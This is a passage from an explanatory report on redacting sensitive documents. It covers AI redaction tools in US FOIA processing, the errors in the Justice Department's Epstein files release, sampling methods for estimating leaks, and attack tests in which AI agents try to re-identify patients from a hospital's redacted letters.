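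In ten notes from the Texas Children's Hospital study by Palacios and colleagues, trained staff working without a program had found only about 87% of the identifiers. An expert who checked a sample of the marks that only the models had made confirmed every one. The staff had overlooked those identifiers while reading, but the expert recognized them once they were marked. The staff probably did better on the other notes, since these ten were the ones where they and the models disagreed most.

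That comparison does not show whether a program's marks make a reviewer less watchful. *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* (Yildirim, 2026) raises this worry about government reviewers and describes automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system over one's own judgment. RedactionBench offers a little support for the worry, because its participants' final redactions depended partly on the redactions already on the page. However, the participants were not professionals, and a trained reviewer may rely less on existing redactions.

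The hospital can measure this for its own staff. It removes 50 of the program's correct marks at random, gives the letters to a reviewer who doesn't know which marks are missing, and counts how many she restores. If she restores 30, her catch rate is 60%. At that rate she would find about 24 of the program's 40 real omissions, but the actual number would probably be lower, because the identifiers a program misses tend to be harder to spot than the ones it finds.

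### Government agencies in late 2026

US agencies that use AI to redact say that a person will make the final decision. Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security, is acquiring Google tools that suggest redactions in records requested under the Freedom of Information Act. The Washington Post reported the plan in September 2026 from agency documents, and 24matins' *L'IA va aider l'État américain à noircir ses documents* (2026) relays the details. Homeland Security expected to use automated help on more than 10% of requests by the end of that month, or about 100,000 to 140,000 documents. One request can involve thousands of documents, so the document count may actually be a count of requests.

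Other agencies have narrower tools. The Interior Department uses Microsoft software to find messages that attorney-client privilege might cover, and the Justice Department uses Veritone's aiWARE to redact video. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is developing its own system, FRED. Robles (2026) reported on November 30, in *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches 'radical transparency' website*, that the department was testing AI on FOIA requests.

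Homeland Security's staff are supposed to examine each record before it is released, which the department says will ensure that requesters get accurate and complete information. It is unclear from this whether staff will read whole records or only the passages the program suggests redacting. The difference matters, as the example of the 100 letters shows, because a reviewer who reads only the suggestions can restore text that was hidden needlessly but cannot find a name the program missed.

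The promise of human review also predates the current tools. In 2023 the nonprofit research organization MITRE had a prototype that suggested redactions under at least three of the Act's nine exemptions. In MITRE's *NBC News* notice about the tool, a MITRE manager says that "humans are still going to have to make the decisions."

Agencies argue that they need AI because of the volume of requests. They received more than 928,000 requests in 2022 and a record 1.7 million in the 2025 fiscal year, when the backlog also reached a record. Agencies have 20 days by law to respond, but a simple request to the Education Department took 171 days on average. Jason Baron, a professor at the University of Maryland, has argued that agencies will routinely face tens or hundreds of thousands of records per search, which would take many years to read by hand, and that the problem is "simply unsolvable without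 AI."

Baron's argument is strongest for finding records. For redaction, the backlog makes agencies want AI's help but also leaves staff less time to check its work. If an agency saves time because its reviewers read less, it has weakened the safeguard it promised. For requesters, the more likely harm is a needless redaction that a hurried reviewer approves. A freedom-of-information expert at the University of Florida told the Post that AI could give the government "a very powerful tool for secrecy."

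### Grading the tasks by risk

Adam Marshall, a lawyer who has spent more than a decade suing for records on behalf of journalists, proposes that agencies grade each task by how likely AI is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, and treat it accordingly. He borrows this test from the European Union's AI Act in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, published in September 2026. Agencies would also have to measure whether a tool gets more releasable information to the public faster.

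The low-risk tasks in his scheme are acknowledging a request, answering questions about its progress, and sorting and de-duplicating documents, because AI does them well and mistakes matter little. The highest-risk tasks are the decisions at the core of the law, which presumably include what to withhold. Marshall notes that agencies have little official guidance on this. A federal advisory subcommittee asked the Justice Department in 2024 to issue some, but the department has not done so. The White House budget office's 2025 memo on "high-impact" government AI does not include freedom-of-information work in its list of uses presumed to be high-impact.

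The scheme makes sense for redaction, where approving a box over a telephone number takes less judgment than deciding whether a memo is deliberative. But de-duplication may not belong among the low-risk tasks. In the Epstein release, a wrong "duplicate" tag kept records from the public for weeks, and the department corrected the error only after news organizations noticed that some records were missing.

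### Thirty days

President Trump signed the Epstein Files Transparency Act on November 19, 2025. It gave the Justice Department 30 days to publish its unclassified records on Jeffrey Epstein and Ghislaine Maxwell in a searchable, downloadable form. Rye (2026) sets out the terms in a critical blog post, *The Justice Department Wrote Down How to Make the Epstein Files Disappear*. The department could hide victims' identifying information, child sexual abuse material, anything that would jeopardize an active investigation, images of death or injury, and properly classified information. It could not hide anything to spare a person embarrassment, and it had to publish a written justification for every redaction.

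On the December 19 deadline, the Justice Department (2025) told Congress that 187 attorneys had read the files and another 25 had checked their work. Lawyers for victims had helped the department list more than 1,200 names of victims and relatives. The list was still changing because one office had supplied more victim information that week and some files needed further review.

The department released hundreds of thousands of pages that day, a small part of the whole. Representative Ro Khanna, who co-wrote the law, told CNN that the department had released 2.5 of its 300 gigabytes (Fortune, 2025). By the end of the month, more than 400 attorneys were working on a review of 5.2 million files, according to another Fortune article (2025). Raw Story's *'Destroy people's lives'* (2026) describes a written complaint by an FBI employee, who warned that the rush could "destroy people's lives" and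 feared that managers would use the resulting mistakes to justify firing staff.

### Who made the copy-and-paste errors

Within days, readers found that they could copy blacked-out text from some of the PDFs on the department's site. Early coverage blamed the department. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ erroneously discloses information meant to be redacted from Epstein files* suggested that officials had drawn black boxes instead of using Adobe's redaction tool.

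In *Botched Epstein redactions trace back to Virgin Islands' 2020 civil racketeering case*, the CNN reporter Marshall Cohen traced one faulty document to a February 2021 court filing, in which the US Virgin Islands attorney general's office appears to have made the error. Someone attached the filing to a related case in 2022, and the Justice Department later posted that case's entire docket. Wyatt found the department's newly redacted files sound but saw the same fault in an exhibit to a complaint against JPMorgan Chase. He attributed the bad redactions to the department's past practices, though Cohen's account casts doubt on that explanation for at least one of them.

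The department still published the file. It had posted already public material in a separate category, without the "EFTA" page numbers it put on newly reviewed documents. A program that checks for rectangles on top of text would have flagged the filing no matter who had redacted it.

### The protocol of January 4

The Justice Department gave its reviewers written rules from the start and revised them as the work went on. The January 4, 2026 version, *Attorney Review Protocol for Epstein Files* (2026), is nine pages long. Reviewers first gave each document one of five tags: responsive, non-responsive, duplicate, error or foreign language. If they chose "non-responsive" or "duplicate", they moved on without redacting anything. They judged each email and each attachment separately.

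In responsive documents, reviewers had to remove victims' names, birth dates, addresses, employers, medical details and anything else that could identify them, including the names of relatives and associates. They had to cover every woman's face in pictures, except Maxwell's and those of well-known public figures, because they could not tell who was a victim. They also had to remove the names of most government employees. For Epstein, they were to hide only his Social Security number and telephone numbers, and to leave his email addresses visible.

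The rules combined a fixed list with judgment in context, as the hospital's rule for Hoyt's letter does. For example, some witnesses had testified under false first names that were too common to list, so reviewers had to judge from each document whether such a name referred to the witness. Reviewers also had to report it if a document suggested that an unlisted person was a victim.

Software helped reviewers in one way, by highlighting the listed victims' names on the screen. The department warned them that the highlighting could miss misspelled names and mark the wrong people, and that it did not work in Excel files or images. Reviewers had to read those spreadsheets and images very quickly and without highlighting, after many pages where the names stood out in color.

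### Five hundred reviewers

On January 30 the Justice Department published more than 3 million additional pages, along with about 180,000 images and 2,000 videos, bringing the total to nearly 3.5 million pages. According to its *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2026) letter to Congress, more than 500 people carried out the first review. Forty specialist attorneys then checked samples of their work. For certain court-protected material, prosecutors in New York also reviewed every document in which a search found a known victim's name, and a random sample of the rest.

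Reviewers had to work fast. The department had collected more than 6 million pages, or over 12,000 for each of 500 reviewers. Spread over the 72 days since the law was signed, that is about 170 pages per reviewer per day, with no days off. Most reviewers joined after the signing, so their daily load was probably heavier, although they could pass over duplicates quickly. Even if only one page in 10,000 exposed a victim, 3.5 million pages would contain 350 such pages.

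The second review checked only a sample, so it could not have caught most errors of that kind. When its attorneys found a common mistake, they told the first reviewers, who could look for it elsewhere. This works for a misunderstanding that many reviewers share, but a name that one tired reader missed on one page will usually be outside the sample.

The department told Congress to expect inconsistencies. Victims' lawyers kept sending names during the review, and the department removed some names from the list after deciding they no longer needed protection. Reviewers left those names visible from then on, but earlier redactions of them could remain.

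### Survivors exposed

Some of the January files identified victims. Richer (2026) reports in *Justice Department publishes missing Epstein files involving uncorroborated claim about Trump* that the department had released nude photographs showing the faces of potential victims, as well as names, email addresses and other details that reviewers had missed or only partly covered. A Wall Street Journal review found the names of at least 43 victims. Survivors claimed in court that the release exposed identifying information about more than 100 victims. Officials said errors were inevitable given the volume of material, the number of lawyers and the deadline.

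Congress set the deadline, but the department had already missed it by six weeks when it published most of the files. A computer can search the finished text for 1,200 names in hours. Such a search would not have found faces or misspellings, but the deadline is a much weaker excuse for failing to redact names spelled as they were on the list.

### Too much hidden, and some of it uncounted

In February 2026, Republican and Democratic lawmakers read unredacted files at the Justice Department and said it had wrongly blacked out parts of them, according to ABC News' *Lawmakers who reviewed unredacted Epstein files blast DOJ over blacked-out names* (2026). Kaur had already noted a document in which Trump's name was hidden in one version and visible in another. The changes to the victim list might explain some mismatches between copies, but they don't explain that one.

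The lawyer and broadcaster Katie Phang sued over the withheld records. A judge ordered the department to unredact several files or explain why it could not, as reported in CBS News' *Judge orders DOJ to either unredact more Epstein files or explain why*. At the end of July the court was examining whether the department had redacted the files properly, according to Scripps News' *Judge reviewing whether DOJ over-redacted Epstein documents* (2026).

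One redaction that Phang found hid an email address of Epstein's, which is a plain mistake under the January protocol. A reviewer who remembered the general rule about email addresses but forgot the exception would make this error, and so would a program that masked everything that looked like an email address.

The release also left out whole documents. In March, after news organizations noticed that it included only one of four interviews with the same woman, the department published summaries of FBI interviews that it said reviewers had "incorrectly coded as duplicative". The department also treated handwritten FBI notes as duplicates of typed reports. Judge Emmet Sullivan rejected that argument and ordered the notes published by November 23, but the department appealed on November 17 (Jana, 2026, *Justice Department Appeals Order to Release Epstein FBI Interview Notes*).

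The department had also left out foreign-language documents because its first reviewers could not tell whether they were relevant. A judge ordered it to start reviewing them, and on October 28 an appeals court refused to pause that order. The department maintains that Phang has no right to sue, according to The Dispute Index's *Phang v. Blanche* (2026).

Rye argues that the tags made such omissions hard to detect. The law requires a published reason for each redaction, but a document tagged as a duplicate has no redactions and so needs no reason. Under the protocol, reviewers were also to tag victims' school records and yearbooks as non-responsive. Rye accepts that this protected victims but objects that it left no public record of what the department withheld. He believes these tags account for most of the gap between the 6 million pages collected and the 3.5 million published. The department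 says it deliberately collected too much and that many files were copies. Without a log of the tags, outsiders cannot tell how many were wrong.

### The FBI's own names

On November 23, 2026, the FBI published internal emails showing that the release had also named FBI staff. Raw Story's *FBI security scare as it reveals own staff 'inadvertently' named* (2026) reports that they worked in the division that helped process the Epstein files. In one 15-day stretch before the January release, the effort processed 594,365 files, or nearly 40,000 a day.

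By February 3 an official in the division had identified 75 documents to take down. A week later she told colleagues that a bot was searching the Justice Department's website for their names, and that she was still working with the FBI's lawyers on the next steps. On February 18 the division invited its staff to a safety briefing.

The protocol had required reviewers to remove these names. But the highlighting it described covered only the confidential list of victims, and the department told Congress that its reviewers had spent nearly all their time protecting victims. Staff names seem to have been removed only when reviewers noticed them. The FBI knows who works for it, so it could have run the bot's search on the files before they went online.

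### Whether AI was involved

In November a sworn declaration in Phang's case named Everlaw, a document-review platform, as the software the department had used. According to Raw Story's *DOJ's 'egregious' Jeffrey Epstein redactions flagged by legal expert* (2026), Everlaw offers generative AI tools, but it was unclear whether reviewers had used them. The filings also included instructions for applying redactions in batches, which lawyers can do without AI. Phang (2026) told her readers that the department had admitted using AI software to redact and withhold documents, which goes further than what is known of the declaration.

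The department's papers mostly describe human work. Its attorneys marked passages with the platform's redaction tool, and it told Congress about "the necessity for manual review". That does not rule out the use of AI at some stage. Sullivan ordered the department to produce its administrative record by December 1, which could show what instructions the reviewers had. On the present evidence, the Epstein release tested hurried human review with simple name matching, so its errors should not be counted against AI redaction.

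The Epstein files release weakens the assumption that AI redaction is safe if it matches human review. A language model might have done better on misspelled names and contextual clues, where the highlighting was weak. But it would still have left many names for people to find, even at the 96% recall of the best model in the Texas study.

### Which step should have caught each error

| What went wrong | Step that should have caught it |
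|---|---|
| Readers copied hidden text from an old court filing | Checking every finished file before posting it, including files that someone else redacted |
| Survivors' names stayed in the text | Searching the whole release for each name and its likely misspellings after the last change to the list |
| Faces and personal details stayed in pictures | A separate review of every image by people who do nothing else |
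| FBI staff names stayed in the text | Adding staff to the list of names before the search |
| Someone hid Epstein's email address | Checking redactions against the written exceptions |
| Copies of one document had different redactions | Grouping the copies and comparing their marks |
| Interview summaries stayed out as duplicates | Having a second person compare each supposed duplicate with the original |
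| Foreign-language files went unread | Hiring translators when planning the review |

Some of these causes are better established than others. Cohen traced the filing, and the department itself blamed the duplicate tag, but how each survivor's name got through is not public. A reviewer may have overlooked the name, it may have been missing from the list, or someone may have marked it and then lost the mark when exporting the file. Each of these errors needs a different fix, so an agency should record who reviewed each page, which version of the list they used and what the program suggested.

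### Correction after release

The department set up an inbox where victims could report exposed information, and it withdrew and replaced files. It had begun withdrawing material within days of the first release, when it took down a photograph of Trump, citing victims' rights, and then restored it. Withdrawing a file stops new readers from getting it from the department but doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded, and the law had required the department to make the files easy to download.

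Replacing a single file can draw attention to the mistake. A gap in the page numbers shows that the agency has removed something, and anyone who has both versions can compare them. An agency can reduce this risk by reissuing a large batch at once, with new numbers throughout, so the corrected page does not stand out. It should also warn the people affected before it announces a correction, since the announcement can prompt readers to look for old copies.

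Search engines and chatbots spread the material further. A search company can drop a page from its results and delete its stored copy. A chatbot that searches the web as it answers may still find a copy of a withdrawn file on another site. If a model learned a name during training, removing the page doesn't change the model, so its developer has to block the name in answers or retrain the model.

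Survivors allege in a federal lawsuit in California that the Justice Department published identifying information about more than 100 of them, and that Google and xAI, the company behind Grok, continue to republish it. All three defendants asked the court to throw out the claims, arguing that the disclosure wasn't willful, according to Law360's *DOJ Says Revealing Epstein Survivor IDs Wasn't Intentional*. Willfulness matters because the Privacy Act, which governs federal agencies' records about individuals, allows damages only for intentional or willful violations.

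IBTimes UK's *Judge Allows Epstein Survivors' Privacy Lawsuit to Proceed* (2026) reported on November 26 that a judge had let five survivors' Privacy Act claim against the department go forward. The ruling does not decide whether the department broke the law. The department's own papers could support either side. The layers of review suggest that it tried to protect victims, but the protocol's warnings about images and misspelled names show that it knew where the review was likely to fail. Even if the survivors win, the claim cannot make Google or xAI delete anything, because the Act binds only federal agencies.

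## Measuring what was missed before release

Suppose Dr. Hoyt's hospital has redacted 100,000 letters, too many for staff to reread. They can instead read a random sample and estimate how many of the letters still leak, meaning they show at least one item the hospital meant to remove.

### What a clean sample proves

If a share p of the letters leak, the chance that n randomly chosen letters are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The hospital wants the largest p that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time:

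(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when reading about an operation with no recorded complications. They recommended it for samples of more than 30.

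A clean sample of 300 letters therefore gives 95% confidence that no more than 1% of the batch leaks. In a batch of 100,000, that could still mean up to about 1,000 leaking letters, though the true number may be zero. To lower the limit to 10 letters, the hospital would need a clean sample of about 30,000. An exact calculation gives about 26,000, because the sample is a large part of the batch. At five minutes a letter, one person would need more than a year to read 30,000.

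The simple formula no longer works once the sample contains a leak, a shortcoming that *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. The same reasoning still gives a limit, though:

| Leaking letters in a sample of 300 | Upper limit on the share that leak | Upper limit for 100,000 letters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 1,600 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 2,100 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 2,600 |

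After finding a leak, the hospital should look for its cause, fix the whole batch and draw a new sample. If it corrects only the letters it read and keeps sampling until one sample has no leaks, that sample is weak evidence that the batch is safe. If 1% of letters leak, each sample of 300 has a 5% chance of containing no leaks, and ten samples have a 40% chance of including at least one without leaks.

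### When the checker misses leaks

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that when a drug trial reports no side effects, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The hospital should ask the same about its checkers. If they notice only 80% of the leaking letters they read, a sample of 300 counts as only 240, and the upper limit rises from 1% (1,000 leaking letters) to 3 ÷ 240, or 1.25% (1,250 letters).

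Even 80% may be optimistic. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of lawsuits in which human reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents. Three of the paper's five authors work for Relativity, which sells AI review software, and judging relevance is harder than seeing whether a telephone number is visible. But if the hospital's checkers missed 75% of leaks, a clean sample of 300 would still be compatible with 4,000 leaking letters.

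The hospital can test its checkers as it tests its reviewers, by secretly removing 50 correct marks. If a checker restores 40 of them, her measured rate is 80%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. At 67%, the upper limit would be about 1.5%.

Ahmadia and colleagues also recommend that checkers judge each document before seeing the original decision, then reconsider any disagreement and log every change of mind. For redaction, the checker would start from an unmarked copy.

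### Comparing two detectors

Another method uses the overlap between two detectors to estimate what both missed. Suppose one detector finds 900 real identifiers, the other finds 880, and 820 appear on both lists. Together they find 900 + 880 − 820 = 960 distinct identifiers.

The second program found 820 of the first program's 900, or 91.1%. If it finds the same share of all identifiers, its 880 are 91.1% of the total:

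Estimated total = 900 × 880 ÷ 820 ≈ 966

Both programs would then have missed the same six or so identifiers. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Someone first has to remove needless redactions from both lists, because a harmless word that only one program redacted makes the estimate too high.

The larger problem usually makes the estimate too low. The formula assumes the second program is as good at finding items the first missed as it is at finding items the first caught. Suppose the letters also contain 40 building names that neither program recognizes. None of the three counts changes, so the estimate of missed items is still six, but the true number is 46.

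Burkin's results allow a check of the formula, because the notes contained a known total of 844 identifiers. His recognizer found about 734, his language model about 807, and the two together 833. The formula predicts that both missed about four, but they missed 11. Those two detectors work in quite different ways, so two language models may share even more of their misses. Palacios and colleagues compared three language models and found that, in each pair, both models missed 30% to 43% of the identifiers that at least one of them missed. If each model missed 3% of identifiers independently, that share would be under 2%.

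The hospital should therefore treat the two-detector estimate as a likely minimum. It should also avoid using two runs of the same model as the detectors. Their lists may be nearly identical, which would put the estimate close to zero no matter how much both runs missed.

### Sampling by risk group

A random sample of 300 letters may contain very few of the kinds most likely to leak. If 1,000 of the 100,000 letters are handwritten, the sample will include about three of them. The hospital can instead sort the letters into groups and sample each group separately. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a similar practice in drug safety, where researchers can apply the rule of three separately to age and sex groups.

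Here is an invented result. A letter that fits several groups goes into the one the hospital considers riskiest.

| Group | Letters | Sampled | Leaking | Estimated leaks in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary typed text | 90,000 | 600 | 0 | 0 (limit 450) |
| Tables | 5,000 | 300 | 3 | 50 |
| Attachments | 3,000 | 300 | 6 | 60 |
| Foreign languages | 1,000 | 300 | 15 | 50 |
| Handwriting | 1,000 | 300 | 60 | 200 |

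The estimates add up to 360 leaking letters. The hospital must calculate each group's estimate separately before adding them, because it deliberately read so many of the risky letters. If it divided the 84 leaks by the 1,800 letters sampled, it would get 4.7% and conclude that about 4,700 letters leak.

More than half of the estimated leaks in the table are in the 1,000 handwritten letters, so rereading all of them would be a good use of reviewers' time. The sample of ordinary letters had no leaks, but there are so many ordinary letters that up to 450 could still contain one.

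Ahmadia and colleagues think simple random sampling is enough for most lawsuits and would divide documents into groups only when there is a specific reason to expect differences between them. In redaction, there is often such a reason. For example, the name highlighting used in the Epstein review did not work in spreadsheets or images.

### Planted identifiers

The hospital can also test the redaction program by planting invented names, dates and numbers in copies of its letters. The hospital knows what it planted, so it needs no answer key. If the program catches all 300 planted items, then by the rule of three, it probably misses no more than 1% of items like them.

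Invented identifiers may differ from real ones. Burkin's discharge summaries had blanks where the real details had been, and he filled these with invented ones. He warns that such details may be more regular than real ones, and that using one identity throughout a note favors programs that look for repeated names. But his invented hospitals and cities put the dictionary-based program deid at a disadvantage, because they were on no real list.

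The result also depends on where names are planted. In Burkin's test, one recognizer from Stanford and the University of Pennsylvania found more than 99% of the invented details where the nearby words made clear what kind of detail belonged there, but only 40.7% of the names he had put into the remaining blanks. A hospital that plants names only after "Mrs." or "Dr." would therefore overestimate how many names its software finds.

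Employees can plant only what they think of. They might include misspellings, table cells and handwritten notes in the margin, but they won't plant "Mill House" if nobody remembers that it means the alcohol clinic. Planting an invented surname also doesn't test whether the program would notice a revealing fact, such as the fire at Joan Tarrant's clinic.

### Weighting by harm

A count of leaks gives every item the same weight. Suppose a police department is choosing between a program that leaks 200 office telephone numbers and one that leaks a single informant's name. The second has better recall, but its one mistake could get someone killed. If the department counts each telephone number as 1 point and an informant's name as 1,000, the first program's leaks total 200 points and the second's total 1,000, so the first is the better choice.

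The weights are a matter of judgment, so the department should set them before it sees the results. It should also report the most dangerous leaks separately, since a total can hide them.

Random sampling is a poor way to look for rare, very harmful leaks. If 20 pages in a release of 100,000 name an informant, a random sample of 300 pages has only a 6% chance of including any of them, so the program could fail on all 20 and the sample would probably not show it. The department should search for every page that might mention an informant and have someone read them all.

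### How lawyers measure what they left behind

Lawyers face a related problem in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side hands over relevant documents. They may search millions of files and discard most of them as irrelevant. They call the discarded files the null set. The elusion rate is the share of the null set that is relevant.

In a case about the price of the drug Acthar, both sides agreed to use keyword searches but disagreed about checking the documents those searches did not return, known as the null set. The plaintiffs wanted a random sample of the null set with 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error, which requires about 2,400 documents. The manufacturer objected to the cost but gave no evidence of it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found the sample reasonable and proportionate in its *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically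 Stored Information* (2018).

A margin of two percentage points is too wide for a hospital worried about leaks in one letter per thousand. If none of the 2,400 documents contained a leak, however, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the leak rate at about 0.125%.

A low elusion rate can also mislead when it represents many documents. The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023) describes a 2013 case about Biomet hip implants, in which sampling put the elusion rate between 0.55% and 1.33%. Those percentages represented 85,800 to 207,480 relevant documents, but the judge concluded that further review would find a "comparatively modest number" of documents.

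A low elusion rate also does not imply high recall. Ahmadia and colleagues give an example with 500,000 documents, about 10,000 of them relevant. Reviewers sample 1,500 of the discarded documents and find 10 relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.67%. The estimated recall is only 67%, and the true figure could be anywhere from 41% to 83%. The range is so wide because the sample contained only 10 relevant documents.

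For this reason, The Future Society/IEEE suggest larger default samples of 6,000 documents from those that search terms exclude, or 3,400 from those that reviewers reject. As a rough standard for search terms, they suggest capturing ten relevant documents for each one missed. They add that a few important misses can matter more than many trivial ones. Misses are harder to correct in redaction, because a hospital cannot take back a name it has released, whereas a party to a lawsuit can hand over a missed document later. Applied to redaction, the ten-to-one standard would allow one identifier in 11 to leak.

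ACEDS, an association of discovery specialists, warns that sampling only the null set can overestimate recall. It recommends also sampling documents people have reviewed, including those they rejected. The hospital should likewise draw its sample from the finished release, including letters an employee has already approved.

Courts do not always make parties share these figures. In July 2026 a federal court in California refused to make LinkedIn disclose elusion estimates for a generative AI review tool. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, explain that the plaintiffs had cited only the number of documents, 204,444, rather than a specific fault in the results. A patient who wanted similar figures from the hospital would struggle to identify a specific fault before the letters were public.

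### Measuring over-redaction

The same sample can show how much the hospital removed needlessly. The checker compares each redaction with the original letter and records whether the hospital's rule required it. If 300 letters contain 6,000 redactions and 900 of them were needless, precision is 85%.

She should also record how much harmless text the hospital lost, because precision can make the damage look worse than it is. On Burkin's nursing notes, his highest-recall combination had a precision of 54% but removed only 0.57% of the harmless text. Philter, an older rule-based program, had a precision of 6.7% and removed 7.8%. Even a small loss can matter if the missing words are drug names.

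A second person should review apparent mistakes. In the Texas study, experts corrected the answer key for ten notes, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still made more than 300 redactions in those notes that did not match the key. An informal check suggested that many were real identifiers missing from the key, so Palacios and colleagues treat the count as an upper limit on over-redaction.

An agency also has to sample the documents it withheld completely. The Justice Department left out about 2.5 million of the pages it had collected when it made the Epstein release. A random sample of those pages could have shown how often reviewers wrongly tagged documents as duplicates.

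### Reading an accuracy claim

If a vendor tells the hospital that its program is "99% accurate", the hospital first needs to know what the vendor counted. If 95% of the words in a letter are harmless, a program that removes nothing is 95% accurate by word. Recall can mislead too, because some tests count an identifier as found if the program covers any part of it. By that measure, Philter found 99.4% of the identifiers in Burkin's discharge summaries, but it covered only 83.3% of their characters. Neither figure shows how many of the summaries leaked an identifier.

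The vendor also has to describe the documents it used for testing and say whether it developed the program on them. OpenAI's Privacy Filter found 33% of the identifiers in Burkin's nursing notes, 29% in his discharge summaries and 70% in invented medical queries. A vendor could truthfully report only the last figure, but the hospital would then learn little about how well the program works on its own letters.

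The hospital also needs to know who wrote the answer key, which rule they followed and how they checked for omissions.

Finally, the vendor should give a confidence interval for recall. A program that catches 99 of 100 identifiers and one that catches 9,900 of 10,000 both have a measured recall of 99%. If the identifiers are independent, the first program's true recall could plausibly be as low as 95%, while the second's is almost certainly between 98.8% and 99.2%.

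Identifiers are often not independent, because one patient's notes repeat the same names and dates. Burkin therefore calculated his intervals by repeatedly resampling whole patients. For Privacy Filter on the nursing notes, this gave a range of 26% to 39%, about twice as wide as if he had treated each identifier as independent.

A usable claim might read like this invented one:

> We tested version 4.2 on 400 randomly chosen letters from a children's hospital that played no part in its development. The program completely covered 98.2% of 21,000 identifiers (95% confidence interval, resampled by patient: 97.6% to 98.7%). At least one identifier remained visible in 31% of the letters. The program's redactions were correct 88% of the time. Two clerks marked the letters separately under Safe Harbor, and a third resolved their disagreements and reviewed every passage that only the program had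 marked.

The hospital would still have to test the program on its own letters, but it could see from this claim that nearly a third of the vendor's test letters leaked.

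## Attacking the redacted version and deciding on release

Dr. Hoyt's hospital samples its redacted letters to estimate how many still show an item it meant to remove. It also needs to know how many patients a reader could identify from the letters it redacted as planned. To find out, it runs an attack test, in which it tries to recover the hidden information before releasing anything. It can check every guess against the original letters.

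### The steps of an attack test

1. Decide what the attacker knows, which tools they have and how much they can spend.
2. Set the result that would be good enough for release.
3. Draw a random sample of finished letters. Add a few control letters that a competent attacker should be able to solve.
4. Check the sampled files for hidden text, old revisions and revealing gaps.
5. Give each letter to an AI agent with web search. Ask it to fill the blanks, name the patient, list other candidates and rate its confidence.
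6. Have an employee compare the answers with the originals, which the agent never receives.
7. Find the clue behind each correct answer, remove clues of that kind from the whole batch, and test a new sample.

A control letter might keep both the name of Cobb's Ferry and the fire at the clinic. If the agent cannot find Joan Tarrant from that letter, its failure on the other letters is weak evidence that the redaction worked.

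For the first step, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a "motivated intruder" in *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* This is a reasonably competent person who uses the internet, libraries and public records, questions people who know the subject, and may even advertise for information. The hospital cannot call people in Cobb's Ferry to see what they would reveal, because that would start rumors. But it can write their likely answers into the agent's instructions, such as a list of six women who see Dr. Hoyt.

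The attacker's knowledge can matter more than the choice of model. Access to the original court rulings, for example, helped Charpentier and Lison's program far more than switching to a reasoning model did. Local news is especially useful for attacking medical records. Palacios and colleagues cite a study in which news reports were enough to match 35 of 81 named patients to their hospital discharge records in Washington State, even though the records contained no names or addresses.

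At the $1 to $4 per profile that Lermen and colleagues paid, attacking 200 letters once would cost $200 to $800. Running the attack several times and pooling the guesses raised the success rate of Charpentier and Lison's simpler model from 12.1% to 14.5%. A stalker who cares about only one patient can spend far more than $4, so the hospital should also attack a few of its most sensitive letters with a much larger budget.

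### Choosing a different and stronger attacker

A model that did not recognize the fire as a clue when it redacted the letter will probably overlook it again when it attacks. As with the rewriting loop, another model may recover information that the first could not. The hospital should therefore attack with the strongest model it can get from a different developer, and preferably with two such models.

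A test published in August 2026 shows how an attacker can be too weak. Arunagiri, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules Using Instruction Tuning*, trained a small model, Phi 3.5, to redact documents by following plain-language rules. It removed more than 95% of the content that people had marked as sensitive. The researchers then gave the redacted documents to a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which restored fewer than 10% of the missing words.

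Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so it was already about two years old. It had also generated the redactor's training data, so the two models probably shared some blind spots. It had no web search, so it could not have found a news story about a fire. The score counted only exact matches of words the redactor had removed, so neither a name left in plain view nor a guess of "vet" for "veterinarian" would have counted. The paper gives no sample size, so nobody can calculate an upper limit from the result.

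Arunagiri and colleagues' redactor can also insert a note beside each redaction explaining, for example, that the hidden text is a full Social Security number. The notes help a reviewer but would also help an attacker, so the publisher has to remove them and run the attack on the version readers will get.

### An earlier test on medical notes

Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), in *DIRI*, attacked notes about heart failure patients at a New York medical center. Their attacker was a small matching program with a list of several thousand patients, including details such as birth dates, addresses and sex. One neural network converted each redacted note into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each patient's details. The program multiplied the two lists together, entry by entry, and added up the results to get a score, s, for each possible match. It then turned the scores into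 probabilities:

Probability of a patient = e^s for that patient ÷ the sum of e^s for all patients

If three patients scored 3, 1 and 0, for example, the first would have a probability of about 84%. The researchers trained the networks on redacted notes whose patients' identities they knew, then tested them on other notes. Training took about ten hours on one graphics card.

After ClinicalBERT, the best of the three redaction tools tested, had masked everything it recognized as an identifier, the program still picked the right patient for 9% of notes. Random guessing would have succeeded less than 0.1% of the time. Some of these matches may have come from identifiers that ClinicalBERT missed, and others from combinations of harmless-looking facts.

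The researchers chose notes that contained many identifiers, so the 9% does not describe typical notes. An early version of the program, which read a shorter passage from whichever note came first, matched only 5% of patients. But the final program made mistakes a person would not. About half of the lightly masked notes it matched wrongly still contained strong clues such as an address, record number or birth date. A current AI agent with the same patient list would probably do better.

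An outsider would not normally have that list, but an employee or a thief might. The experiment is therefore a good test of the hospital's defenses against insiders, while an agent with web search better simulates a stranger.

### Four patients in two hundred

Suppose the hospital attacks a random sample of 200 letters from its batch of 100,000, and each letter is about a different patient. The agent gives these answers:

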